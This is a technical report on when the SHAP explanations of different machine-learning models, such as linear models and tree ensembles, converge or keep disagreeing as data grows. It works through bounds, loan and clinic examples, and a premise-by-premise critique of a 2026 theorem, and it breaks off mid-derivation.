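Part of every model's error is noise that no model can remove. If $f^*$ is the best model in the set, any model whose error exceeds that of $f^*$ by at most $\epsilon$ has a root-mean-square distance of at most $\sqrt\epsilon$ from $f^*$. Two such models are therefore at most $2\sqrt\epsilon$ apart, and if the features are independent, the same limit applies to the root-mean-square difference between their SHAP values. For $\epsilon=0.01$, the limit is 0.2.

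At a tolerance of 0.01, the disagreement can be as large as the explanation itself. Suppose 20% of borrowers default and $f^*$ accounts for a quarter of the variance in defaults. The variance of the outcome is 0.16, so $f^*$ has a variance of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Comparing $f^*$ with a constant model in the two-sided bound shows that its list of SHAP values has a root-mean-square length of at most 0.2, which is also the limit on disagreement. Reducing that limit to a tenth of this length requires a tolerance of 0.0001, a hundredth of the original.

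Two models can reach this limit. If one overstates the effect of age and the other understates it by the same amount, both can have an excess error of $\epsilon$, and their explanations are then $2\sqrt\epsilon$ apart.

More data helps only if it reduces the excess error of the models that people train. A Rashomon set with a fixed tolerance does not converge to $f^*$ as the sample grows. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that the set's size grows exponentially with the number of records. Because it counts the possible patterns of decisions on those records, some growth is inevitable and does not mean that trained models move apart. But "equally accurate within 1%" still describes a model only loosely, however large the sample. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), which keeps only the conclusions about attributions that all models in the set share, gives an example in which one model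 in 1,000 disagrees with the rest. If that model is less accurate than the others, a slightly smaller tolerance excludes it and restores the consensus.

### Why equal labels or equal accuracy are not enough

The bounds assume that the scores are close, and equal labels do not ensure that. Take three independent facts about a loan applicant: missed payments ($m$), high debt ($b$) and short job tenure ($t$). Each is +1 if true and −1 if false, and both values are equally common. Two banks use the scores

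$$f=3m+2b+2t,\qquad g=2m+3b+2t,$$

and reject anyone with a score above zero. In both scores any two facts outweigh the third, so both banks reject exactly those applicants for whom at least two facts are true. For an applicant with all three, the SHAP values are (3, 2, 2) at the first bank and (2, 3, 2) at the second. The main reason for rejection is missed payments at one bank and high debt at the other. The two models have equal accuracy on every possible dataset, so no amount of data could favor one over the other if accuracy were the only criterion.

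In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved a much more general result for gradient-based attributions. They showed that for any binary classifier and any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first. Its gradient matches that of the unrelated function except in an arbitrarily thin zone around the decision boundary. The construction shifts the unrelated function up by a constant where the label is positive and down by a constant where it is negative, which leaves its gradient unchanged.

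Such differences also occur in trained models. On the German Credit data, Black and colleagues found that neural networks with similar accuracy, differing only in the random seed or one training row, shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. Thackshanaramana compared SHAP attributions and found a Spearman correlation below 0.5 for 35.4% of the pairs that agreed on the label. Neither result contradicts the convergence argument, because neither comparison was limited to cases where the models' scores matched.

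### Correlated features: the conditional rule

With correlated features, conditional SHAP keeps the guarantee, and the proof needs no assumption about how the features depend on each other.

Reveal a person's features one at a time in some fixed order. The expected value of $h$ moves from its overall mean to $h(x)$ in $d$ steps. Each step is the part of the new expectation that the earlier features could not predict, so the steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up to $\operatorname{Var}(h)$. The conditional SHAP value of a feature is the average of its step over all orders, and the mean square of an average is never larger than the average of the mean squares. Hence

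$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(f)-\phi(g)\|^2\le\operatorname{Var}(h).$$

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved a slightly weaker version of this result, with $\mathbb{E}[h^2]$ on the right. The lower limit also holds, because the SHAP values of $h$ add up to $h(x)-\mathbb{E}[h]$, and the squares of $d$ numbers add up to at least the square of their sum, divided by $d$. Conditional explanations therefore converge if and only if the scores converge up to a constant.

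These results assume exact conditional expectations. Software has to estimate them, which Miroshnikov and colleagues consider infeasible when there are many features. Errors in the estimates may then lead to different explanations for two models with nearly equal scores.

### Correlated features: the interventional rule

Interventional SHAP also depends on the models' scores for artificial applicants, such as the 22-year-old with thirty years of job tenure. Two models can agree on all real applicants and still disagree on the artificial ones.

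In Lin and colleagues' bound, therefore, $\max|f-g|$ for conditional SHAP covers only inputs that can occur in the data, while for interventional SHAP it covers all inputs. One of their lemmas shows how quickly unrealistic inputs weaken the guarantee. Suppose the two models' probabilities differ by at most 0.01 for the 90% of artificial applicants who are realistic, but by as much as 1 for the other 10%. The gap in $v(S)$ can then be as large as 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, nearly all of it from unrealistic applicants. In experiments with logistic regressions that made similar predictions on the data, Lin and colleagues confirmed that conditional attributions changed less than interventional ones.

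Correlation alone doesn't destroy convergence, however. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, consider the ratio

$$\omega_S(x)=\frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x)},$$

which measures how much more common a combination is among the artificial rows than among the real ones. If this ratio never exceeds some constant $C$, for any $S$, then the mean squared gap between the models on artificial rows is at most $C$ times the gap on real rows. Following the same steps as in Lin and colleagues' proof, but with root-mean-square gaps instead of the largest gap, one gets

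$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(f)-\phi(g)\|^2\le 4dC\;\mathbb{E}[h^2].$$

In the version of the fever-and-cough example where the symptoms tend to occur together, 10% of patients have only a fever and 10% have only a cough. Mixing patients at random raises each share to 25%, so $C$ is 2.5, and convergence on real patients is enough to make the explanations converge. If only 1% of patients had each symptom alone, $C$ would be 25. The explanations would still converge, but the guarantee would be ten times weaker. If no patient ever had just one symptom, $C$ would be infinite and there would be no guarantee, because the data would not determine either model's output for such a patient.

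Liu and colleagues set a stricter requirement, writing that the data determine the interventional values of $f^*$ only if the features are independent or one adds an assumption that rules out arbitrary extrapolation, such as a parametric model. A bounded ratio is a milder condition that is also sufficient. It requires every combination that the explainer constructs to occur often enough in the data, and real datasets with many strongly related features may well violate it.

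### Do boosted trees and neural networks approach the same function?

For flexible model families, only the first step of the argument remains to be established. Large tree ensembles and large neural networks can both approximate almost any $f^*$, but a bank trains an ensemble with a particular depth and number of trees. If those settings stay fixed as the data grow, the set of functions the model can represent also stays fixed, and the model may be misspecified. For instance, an ensemble of trees with one split each is a sum of one-feature functions at any sample size. The model's capacity has to increase with the sample, but slowly enough that the model does not fit noise. Choosing the number of trees by cross-validation is a common way to achieve this. The training algorithm must also find a nearly optimal fit, and for neural networks there is no general guarantee that it will.

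Both models also need the same target. The true probability is the best prediction under both squared error and log loss. A model trained with extra weight on defaults approaches a different function, so its explanations need not converge to those of a model trained without it.

Even when two models' predicted probabilities converge, their explanations in log-odds may still differ. Suppose one model gives a borrower a default probability of 0.001 and the other gives 0.0001. The difference is less than a thousandth in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, and the SHAP values in log-odds have to account for all of it. The argument also holds for log-odds if the predicted probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

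When two such models approach the same function, and the features are independent or the conditions for correlated features hold, the models' SHAP values converge on average. Their global attributions also converge, because a feature's mean absolute SHAP value cannot differ between the models by more than the average difference in its local values. The ranking of two features is guaranteed to converge only if their limiting attributions differ from each other.

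### How fast the disagreement shrinks

By the average bound, SHAP values come together at least as fast as the scores, which can be slow. If each model's typical error falls with the square root of the sample size, a hundred times more data reduces the bound on the disagreement tenfold. If the error falls with the fourth root, the same data reduces the bound only about threefold. For functions of 16 features known only to have bounded second derivatives, a classical result in statistics shows that the best possible worst-case error is of order $n^{-0.1}$, so a hundred times more data reduces that error by little more than a third. Real functions are often simpler than this worst case, but disagreement that vanishes in theory may remain at any sample size a bank will ever have.

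One way around this is to estimate a property of the population rather than of a fitted model. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define $v(S)$ as the best accuracy that any model could achieve with only the features in $S$, measured for instance by $R^2$ or the area under the ROC curve. The Shapley values of this $v$ are therefore the same whichever learner one uses to estimate them. The procedure draws random subsets of features, trains a new model on each, measures its accuracy on held-out data and computes the Shapley values from the results by weighted least squares.

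They proved that the estimates approach the population values at the square-root rate, with valid confidence intervals, if among other conditions each model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. A rate this slow is enough because the best model maximizes accuracy, and near a maximum a small error in the model lowers accuracy by only about the square of that error. The square of $n^{-1/4}$ is $n^{-1/2}$. Boosted trees do not necessarily meet this requirement, but in simulations with 200 features and 500 to 4,000 rows, the coverage of their 95% intervals rose to about 95%. The simulations were favorable to boosted trees, because the true function had no interactions and each tree had one split.

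Williamson and Feng also compared boosted trees and neural networks that predicted death in hospital from 37 features in 4,000 intensive-care records. The two models' feature rankings had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.71 for population importance but only 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP values. This fits the idea that a common target improves agreement, but it is weak evidence about sample size because they tested only one sample size. The two measures also differ in kind, since population importance concerns accuracy and SHAP concerns the size of the predictions. Many of the features were the minimum, mean and maximum of the same measurement, and interventional SHAP has its weakest guarantee for such strongly related features. The models still disagreed somewhat on population importance, and the confidence intervals were wide.

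The method does not help the individual applicant. Williamson and Feng write that valid inference for a single observation appears "difficult, if not impossible".

Whitehouse and colleagues instead study the SHAP values of $f^*$ itself, under the interventional rule. The obvious method is to fit a model, compute its SHAP values and average their absolute values or squares. This average is not at a maximum at the true function, so the model's errors enter it in full rather than squared. Ordinary confidence intervals would be valid only if the model's error shrank faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is generally impossible even for a correctly specified parametric model. They therefore add correction terms that cancel the leading errors, so that for the mean squared SHAP value the model's error only has to shrink at a rate of around $n^{-1/4}$. The more common mean absolute value needs an extra step,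 because the absolute value has a kink at zero, which is the SHAP value of irrelevant features. They replace $|\phi|$ with the smooth function $|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$ and let $\beta$ grow with the sample size at a controlled rate.

For the SHAP value at a single point, they cite a method by Miftachov and colleagues that gives valid inference under smoothness assumptions but converges more slowly than the square-root rate. Two banks that only explain their own fitted models get neither correction, so their explanations can converge to the same values while still having much larger errors than standard confidence intervals suggest.

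### Gradient attributions need more

Some attribution methods for neural networks use the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a feature changes slightly. These attributions can still disagree when the models' scores converge, because two curves can be close together and have very different slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a model's score never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it changes the slope by up to 10. If $x$ is the model's only feature, the same addition changes its SHAP value by at most 0.02.

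For gradient attributions to converge, the models' derivatives must converge too, which ordinary consistency results do not guarantee. Tree ensembles are an extreme case because they consist of flat steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere, no matter how closely the steps follow $f^*$. A tree ensemble and a neural network could both approach the same sloping function and agree on every score in the limit without their gradients converging.

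## How interactions keep linear and tree explanations apart

If $f^*$ is not linear, a linear model and a consistent tree ensemble fail the first condition for convergence, because as the data grow, the tree ensemble approaches $f^*$ and the linear model approaches the linear function closest to $f^*$. The disagreement that remains is the explanation of the part of $f^*$ that the linear function leaves out.

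### What a linear model approaches

Linear regression picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training rows. With unlimited rows, these become the coefficients with the smallest expected squared error in the population, which Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, write as

$$\beta=\arg\min_b \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-b'X)^2\bigr]=\arg\min_b \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f^*(X)-b'X)^2\bigr],$$

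where $X$ includes a constant for the intercept. The two minimizations have the same solution because the noise in $Y$ adds the same amount to the error of every candidate. The resulting function $\beta'X$ is the best linear approximation to $f^*$, and it exists whether or not $f^*$ is linear.

The estimated coefficients approach $\beta$ at the usual square-root rate even if the model is wrong. In *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, White (1980) derived standard errors for this case that remain valid in large samples. A narrow confidence interval therefore shows that an estimate is close to the best linear approximation, which can still be far from $f^*$.

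The same idea applies to logistic regression, whose coefficients approach those with the lowest expected log loss. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to regression methods of this kind. Müller's *Weighted least squares estimators in possibly misspecified nonlinear regression* describes White's 1982 proof that maximum likelihood converges to the member of the model family closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

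### When trees find the interactions

Tree ensembles can represent interactions, but the training algorithm also has to find them. It usually grows a tree greedily, choosing at each step the single split that most reduces the squared error. *Consistency of random forests* (2014) proves that random forests, which average many randomized trees, approach $f^*$ if $f^*$ is additive, meaning a sum of one-feature functions. For functions with interactions, *Consistency of Random Forest Type Algorithms under a Probabilistic Impurity Decrease Condition* (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2023) builds on a condition by Chi and colleagues, which requires that in every rectangular region where $f^*$ varies, some single split removes at least a fixed share of the variance. That paper's framework does not include XGBoost, so this report assumes XGBoost is consistent.

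The product $x_1x_2$ violates the condition when both features are +1 or −1 with equal probability. Splitting on either feature leaves an average of zero in both branches, so the first split gains nothing. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved that the number of rows greedy trees need then grows exponentially with the number of features. If the terms of $f^*$ can be ordered so that each adds at most one new feature, as in $x_1+x_1x_2$, the number of rows needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features, except for special combinations of coefficients.

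Greedy trees need more data to learn an interaction when its features have only weak effects on their own. For $\alpha x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$, Tan and colleagues show that greedy trees need at least on the order of $1/\alpha^2$ rows, which is 10,000 for $\alpha=0.01$. Until a tree ensemble learns an interaction, its explanations may be closer to those of a linear model, so more data can also make the two models' explanations differ more.

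### The limiting disagreement

Assume that the features are independent, that both models minimize squared error, and that the explanations are interventional SHAP values. Split $f^*$ into its functional ANOVA terms $f_S$. Because these terms are uncorrelated, the coefficient of feature $i$ in the best linear approximation depends only on that feature's own term:

$$\beta_i=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,f_i(X_i))}{\operatorname{Var}(X_i)}.$$

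The linear model therefore contains the best straight line through each one-feature curve and no part of any interaction.

Let $r_i$ be the correlation between $X_i$ and $f_i(X_i)$. The straight line leaves a share $1-r_i^2$ of the curve's variance unexplained. The difference $h$ between the two limiting models consists of these leftovers and all the interactions. Since the average squared disagreement is the sum of $\operatorname{Var}(h_S)/|S|$ over all sets of features, its limit is

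$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi^{\text{tree}}_n-\phi^{\text{lin}}_n\|^2=\sum_i(1-r_i^2)\operatorname{Var}(f_i)+\sum_{|S|\ge2}\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_S)}{|S|}.$$

The bound for models with nearly equal scores implies that each model's explanations converge to those of its own limit. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of training rows. It is zero only if every one-feature term is a straight line and there are no interactions.

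### A three-feature example

Let the true risk score of a loan applicant be

$$f^*=x_1+0.5x_2+1.2x_3+x_1x_2,$$

where $x_1$ stands for missed payments, $x_2$ for high debt and $x_3$ for short job tenure. The features are independent with mean zero and variance one. For concreteness, let each be +1 if the fact is true and −1 if it is false, with equal probability. Missed payments then matter only for applicants with high debt, because $x_1+x_1x_2$ is $2x_1$ when $x_2=1$ and zero when $x_2=-1$.

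The product is uncorrelated with all three features, so the best linear approximation simply drops it. For an applicant with all three problems, the limiting explanations are:

| Feature | Linear model | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| High debt | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Short job tenure | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Score | 2.7 | 3.7 |

A bank that rejects everyone with a positive score would reject this applicant under either model. The main reason would be short job tenure under the linear model and missed payments under the tree ensemble. The Spearman correlation is 0.5, equal to the threshold for the lottery rate, and the squared distance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. By the formula, the average squared distance over all applicants is also 0.5, because the interaction has variance 1 and involves two features.

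More data makes the difference clearer. If the outcomes contain no noise, the linear model's coefficient for missed payments still has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$, by the large-sample formula of Buja and colleagues, because random samples contain the combinations of features in slightly different proportions. The standard error is 0.1 with 100 rows and 0.01 with 10,000, so the gap of 0.5 between the coefficient and the tree's limiting attribution grows from 5 standard errors to 50.

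The two models give the same label to six of the eight possible kinds of applicant, so they are not prediction-equivalent on the whole population. For three of those six, the models differ on which feature has the largest absolute attribution. The squared distance between their attributions is 0.5 for all eight kinds. But for an applicant with none of the three problems, both models rank the features identically, so comparing rankings would show no disagreement.

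### Disagreement without an interaction

A linear model can also miss a feature entirely. Liu and colleagues give the example $x_1+2x_1x_2$. If the features are independent with mean zero, the best linear approximation is $x_1$, so the second feature has a SHAP value of zero for every input. At $x_1=x_2=1$, the SHAP values are 2 and 1 for the function itself, but 1 and 0 for the linear model.

A curved one-feature term can have the same effect. Take

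$$f^*=x_1^2+0.5x_2$$

with independent standard normal features. This function has no interaction. But $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ are uncorrelated, because large positive and large negative values of $x_1$ raise the outcome equally, so the best straight line through the curve is flat. The linear model approaches $1+0.5x_2$ and gives $x_1$ nothing. A consistent tree ensemble gives it $x_1^2-1$.

For a person with $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, the tree attributes 3 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$, while the linear model attributes 0 and 0.5. Both models give positive scores, 4.5 for the tree and 1.5 for the linear model, but they rank the two features in opposite order. The limiting disagreement is the variance of $x_1^2$, which is 2, four times that in the three-feature example. Interactions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for a lasting disagreement in values between these two kinds of model, contrary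 to Thackshanaramana's claim that the agreement gap is zero whenever $f^*$ is additive.

### Additive models with flexible curves

Interactions alone decide the matter if the simpler model can fit any curve. A generalized additive model has the form $f_\emptyset+\sum_i f_i(x_i)$, where the data determine the shape of each $f_i$. With independent features, it approaches all the one-feature terms of $f^*$ and drops the interactions. The limiting disagreement with a consistent tree ensemble is then

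$$\sum_{|S|\ge2}\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_S)}{|S|},$$

which is zero if and only if $f^*$ has no interactions. In the squared-feature example, the additive model and the tree ensemble end up with the same explanations.

The same limit applies to two tree ensembles if each tree in one of them has a single split, because that ensemble is also an additive model. Two boosted models that differ only in maximum tree depth can therefore disagree at any sample size. Whether disagreement can persist depends on which functions the models can represent, and this varies among tree-based models.

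The additive model's expected squared error exceeds that of $f^*$ by the total variance of the interactions, and this excess gives an estimate of how large the disagreement can be. Each interaction involves between 2 and $d$ features, so the limiting disagreement is between $1/d$ and $1/2$ of the excess, a slightly narrower range than the general two-sided bound.

Suppose that the outcome has variance 1, that an additive model explains 60% of it, and that a tree ensemble close to $f^*$ explains 64%. The interactions account for a variance of 0.04, so the average squared disagreement is at most 0.02. The average squared length of the tree's explanation is at least 0.60, because SHAP preserves the full variance of one-feature terms. The typical distance between the explanations is therefore at most $\sqrt{0.02/0.60}$, or 18%, of the typical explanation's length. A difference of four percentage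 points in explained variance can correspond to a noticeably larger relative difference between the explanations, though an 18% difference would often leave the top feature unchanged.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend a similar comparison for deciding whether to trust a black-box model's SHAP values. They advise training an additive model on the same data and trusting the SHAP values only if the additive model is as accurate as the black-box model, since otherwise SHAP hides interactions. They also write that additive models with one-feature and two-feature terms often reach state-of-the-art accuracy on tabular data. If so, interactions among three or more features are often weak in such data, and most of the lasting disagreement due to interactions comes from pairs of features.

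### What determines the size of the gap

A stronger interaction increases the distance smoothly but changes the ranking in jumps. Replace $x_1x_2$ in the three-feature example by $c\,x_1x_2$. The linear model's explanation for the applicant with all three problems stays at (1, 0.5, 1.2), while the tree's changes with $c$:

| $c$ | Tree ensemble's attributions | Limiting squared disagreement | Spearman for this applicant |
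|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0, 1.5, 1.2 | 2 | −0.5 |

Doubling the coefficient $c$ quadruples the squared disagreement. The ranking changes only when $c$ passes 0.4, where missed payments overtake job tenure, and again at 1.4, where debt also overtakes it. At $c=0.2$, the two models rank the features identically by absolute value for all eight kinds of applicant, even though the interaction is present and the values never converge.

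SHAP splits an interaction equally among its features, so the effect on disagreement depends on how many features interact. An interaction with variance 1 contributes 1/2 to the squared disagreement if it involves two features and 1/3 if it involves three. An interaction among all $d$ features adds the same amount to every attribution, so by itself it never changes the ranking of the signed values. If the interaction in the loan example were $x_1x_2x_3$, the tree's attributions for the applicant with all three problems would be 1.33, 0.83 and 1.53, which is the same ranking as the linear model's.

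The distribution of the features matters as well, because it determines how much of a function counts as interaction. The fever-and-cough tree gives 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else. If the symptoms are independent and equally common, the results are:

| Share of patients with each symptom | Linear coefficient per symptom | Limiting squared disagreement | As a share of the tree explanation's mean squared length |
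|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 26 | 69% |
| 50% | 40 | 200 | 20% |
| 90% | 72 | 26 | 3% |

When the symptoms are rare, a fever usually occurs without a cough and doesn't change the tree's output, so most of the variation in that output comes from the combination of the two. When they are common, a linear model describes the tree well, because a patient with one symptom nearly always has the other, and losing either one usually lowers the output by the full 80 points.

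Two hospitals with the same $f^*$ could therefore obtain coefficients of 8 and 72 for fever. Buja and colleagues show that the best linear approximation depends on the feature distribution if and only if $f^*$ is nonlinear, so two studies can both be correct even when their slopes seem to contradict each other. The feature distribution also matters for curves. The best straight line explains none of the variance of $x_1^2$ when $x_1$ is standard normal, but 94% of it when $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

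An interaction can exist on one output scale but not another. Suppose the odds of default are 1 to 16 for an applicant with neither missed payments nor high debt, and each of these facts multiplies the odds by 4. The default probability is 6% with neither fact, 20% with one and 50% with both. The second fact adds more than the first, so there is an interaction on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale there is no interaction, because each fact adds 1.39 regardless of the other. Logistic regression can represent this $f^*$ exactly, so its explanations converge to those of a consistent tree ensemble. Linear regression on the same outcomes would leave a gap between the explanations that more data would not close.

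### Closing the gap with product terms

Adding a column with the product $x_1x_2$ to the linear regression removes the disagreement in the three-feature example. The coefficients then approach 1, 0.5, 1.2 and 1, the fitted function approaches $f^*$, and both models' SHAP values for the applicant with all three problems approach (1.5, 1.0, 1.2). Adding a column for $x_1^2$ likewise removes the disagreement in the squared-feature example.

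The explanation has to treat the enlarged model as a function of the original three features. If the software treats the product as a fourth feature, it returns (1, 0.5, 1.2, 1), with a separate entry for the interaction. It also evaluates the model at impossible inputs, where the product does not equal $x_1$ times $x_2$. The attributions then still differ from the tree ensemble's, although the two models make identical predictions.

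With two-valued features, product terms can represent every interaction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the rules "both" and "either", which look like different interactions but contain the same interaction with opposite signs, plus different one-feature terms. When half the patients have each symptom, a tree that gives 80 points to patients with a fever or a cough would therefore have the same limiting disagreement with a linear model, 200, as the tree that requires both symptoms. Adding a single product column to the linear model removes the disagreement in either case.

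With continuous features, adding a product term to the linear model removes only the part of the disagreement that a product can represent. Suppose the interaction is +1 when two standard normal features have the same sign and −1 otherwise. The product $x_1x_2$ explains about 41% of the interaction's variance, so adding it reduces the limiting disagreement from 0.5 to about 0.3. Removing the rest requires more flexible two-feature terms. The number of candidate terms also grows quickly, with 190 pairs and 1,140 triples for 20 features, and each extra coefficient adds estimation error at any finite sample size.

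## The 2026 theorem of persistent disagreement, premise by premise

When $f^*$ contains an interaction, the SHAP values of a linear model and a consistent tree ensemble differ at any sample size. Thackshanaramana's Theorem 1 makes a stronger claim. It concerns rankings rather than values, covers only prediction-equivalent models, and attributes the disagreement entirely to interactions. Several steps of the proof fail, and the theorem is false as stated, but a weaker version is true.

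### The theorem and its four lemmas

The theorem is about the agreement gap $\Delta$ between tree-tree and tree-linear correlations. Suppose $f^*$ contains an interaction of strength $|\alpha_{ij}|>0$ between features $i$ and $j$. Thackshanaramana then makes four claims:

1. The gap is at least some positive constant.
2. It stays above that constant as the data grow without limit.
3. Its expected value is the same for any particular train-test split as it is on average over splits.
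4. It never shrinks when the total interaction strength $\sum|\alpha_{ij}|$ increases.

According to the paper, there is no gap when $f^*$ is additive or when the two model families have the same closure. A family's closure is the set of functions that its members can approximate arbitrarily well, on average over the data.

Lemmas 1 and 2 contrast the two kinds of explanation. With $\bar x_i$ for the mean of feature $i$, they give

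$$\phi_i^{\text{lin}}=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i),\qquad \phi_i^{\text{tree}}=\beta_i(x_i-\bar x_i)+\alpha_{ij}(x_j)\,(x_i-\bar x_i).$$

In the tree's explanation, the credit for feature $i$ depends on the value of feature $j$. Lemma 3 states that the correlation between the attributions of two prediction-equivalent tree models tends to 1. Lemma 4 states that for a prediction-equivalent tree and linear model, this correlation is at most $1-c\,|\alpha_{ij}|$ in the limit, for some universal constant $c>0$. Subtracting the second correlation from the first gives $\Delta\ge c\,|\alpha_{ij}|$ in the limit.

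The idea behind this is sound, since a linear model can't represent an interaction no matter how much data it is trained on. The problem is the inference from that to a statement about rankings.

### Lemma 1 needs independent features or a different value function

Thackshanaramana defines $v(S)$ with the conditional rule. The next line of the proof replaces the expected value of each unknown feature given the known ones, $\mathbb{E}[X_i\mid X_S=x_S]$, with its overall mean, $\mathbb{E}[X_i]$. The two are equal if the features are independent, but usually not otherwise. In earlier work, Lundberg and Lee state the same formula with the condition that the features are independent, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves it under that condition and derives the value function for dependent features separately.

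For example, take two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.8 and a model that simply outputs $x_1$. Conditional SHAP gives

$$\phi_1=x_1-0.4x_2,\qquad \phi_2=0.4x_2,$$

whereas the lemma gives $x_1$ and 0. The error matters for Lemma 2 as well. Thackshanaramana recognizes an interaction by the fact that one feature's attribution depends on another feature's value, and here that happens in a linear model without any interaction.

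This is easy to fix. Chen and colleagues point out that the formula holds for a linear model under the interventional rule, even if the features are correlated.

A second restriction is that logistic regression, the paper's main linear model, is linear only in log-odds. Its explanations are not as simple on the probability scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that the value function there has no closed form, even with two independent normal features. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also shows a case in which the important features rank differently for log-odds than for probabilities.

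For example, suppose the log-odds of default start at $-4$, rise by 2 if the applicant has high debt and fall by 2 if not, and rise by 1.9 if the applicant had a recent bankruptcy. Half of all applicants have high debt, 1% have had a recent bankruptcy, and the two are independent. For an applicant with both, the SHAP values for log-odds are 2.00 for debt and 1.88 for bankruptcy. For probability, they are 0.14 and 0.27, so the order reverses. Lemma 1 therefore applies to logistic regression only if the SHAP values explain log-odds.

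### Lemma 2 needs trees that find the interaction

The proof of Lemma 2 uses a target that is 1 when $x_ix_j$ exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. It relies on the "optimality of tree construction" for the claim that the tree splits on both features. But the usual algorithm is greedy, not optimal, and it can miss an interaction between features that have no effect of their own, as *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) also argues.

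Tan and colleagues quantify this for the product $x_1x_2$. For a single greedy tree with 100 candidate features, their bound implies that the expected squared error is at least half the variance of the interaction unless the data has more than about 7 million rows. With fewer rows, the interaction is largely missing from the tree's explanation too.

The existing consistency theorems do not close this gap for the models in question. *Large Scale Prediction with Decision Trees* (2021) covers forests close to the original random forest algorithm, but again only for additive targets. *Autoencoding Random Forests* (2025) collects conditions under which a forest approaches any continuous $f^*$ uniformly. These include that each tree is honest, meaning it uses separate data to choose splits and to set leaf values, and that every feature has a fixed minimum chance of being split on at each node.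 *Consistency of Honest Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2026) proves uniform convergence for honest trees if, among other conditions, the target is smooth enough and the leaves become narrow everywhere.

Forcing some splits on every feature helps with pure interactions, because the forest then learns $x_1x_2$ even though the first split gains nothing. XGBoost with default settings does neither. Lemma 2 is best read as an assumption that the tree ensemble is consistent for the particular $f^*$.

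### Lemma 3 confuses labels with scores

Lemma 3 is the claim that tree models come to agree with each other. Its proof has four steps:

1. Both models approach the lowest achievable risk and are prediction-equivalent, so the probability that their outputs differ tends to zero.
2. Therefore their values $v(S)$ converge.
3. Therefore their SHAP values converge.
4. Therefore the Spearman correlation tends to 1.

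The word "outputs" changes meaning between the first two steps. Prediction equivalence concerns labels, but $v(S)$ is an average of scores. Equal labels therefore do not guarantee equal explanations, as with the two banks that reject exactly the same applicants but weight missed payments and debt differently.

A more serious problem is that, apart from the name TreeSHAP, nothing in the first three steps depends on the models being trees. If the steps were valid, they would apply equally to a prediction-equivalent tree and linear model. A linear model can reach the lowest possible error rate on labels even when $f^*$ contains an interaction, as the fever-and-cough clinic shows. The two models' explanations would then have to converge, so a valid proof of Lemma 3 along these lines would refute Lemma 4, according to which they do not converge.

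Replacing labels with scores fixes this. Lin and colleagues' bound implies that two models whose scores are close everywhere have close SHAP values. They add that bringing a model closer to its correct form, such as the Bayes classifier, brings its attributions closer to those of the correct model. Two uniformly consistent forests therefore end up with the same SHAP values. The argument now gives the right reason for separating trees from linear models, which is that the linear model's scores approach something else.

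One of the two remaining difficulties is that the third step treats TreeSHAP as a function of the fitted model's outputs. The fever-and-cough tree showed that this is false for the path-dependent version. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example where, for a non-negligible part of the data, even the top feature differs between trees with the same outputs.

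The fourth step assumes that Spearman correlation is continuous, but it jumps at ties. Relevant features can also tie exactly. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that if two correlated features have symmetric roles, some nearly optimal models rank the first above the second and others do the reverse. So no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete at once. Their result concerns global importance and does not prevent the values from converging. But it means the correlation within the tree family can stay below 1 no matter how much data is added, in which case the agreement gap is smaller than the theorem's subtraction suggests.

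### A strong interaction that never changes the order

The theorem depends mostly on Lemma 4, whose proof has two steps. The first is the claim that the set of inputs where feature $i$'s attribution is positive in one model and negative in the other has probability at least $c_1|\alpha_{ij}|$. The second is the claim that the correlation must fall in proportion to that probability, with a citation to a general work on correlation in risk management.

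But an attribution can change sign without changing the feature's rank. A feature whose attribution goes from 0.1 to −0.1 keeps its rank if all the others are at −1 or below. Two features can also swap ranks without either attribution changing sign. Spearman correlation compares one pair of explanations at a time, so the bound only makes sense for an average over inputs.

A model with two features is enough to refute the lemma. Let

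$$f^*=a\,x_1+b\,x_2+c\,x_1x_2,$$

where the features are independent with mean zero. (From here on, $c$ is the interaction coefficient rather than the constant in Lemma 4.) Under squared error, the linear model drops the product, as before, and approaches

$$g=a\,x_1+b\,x_2,$$

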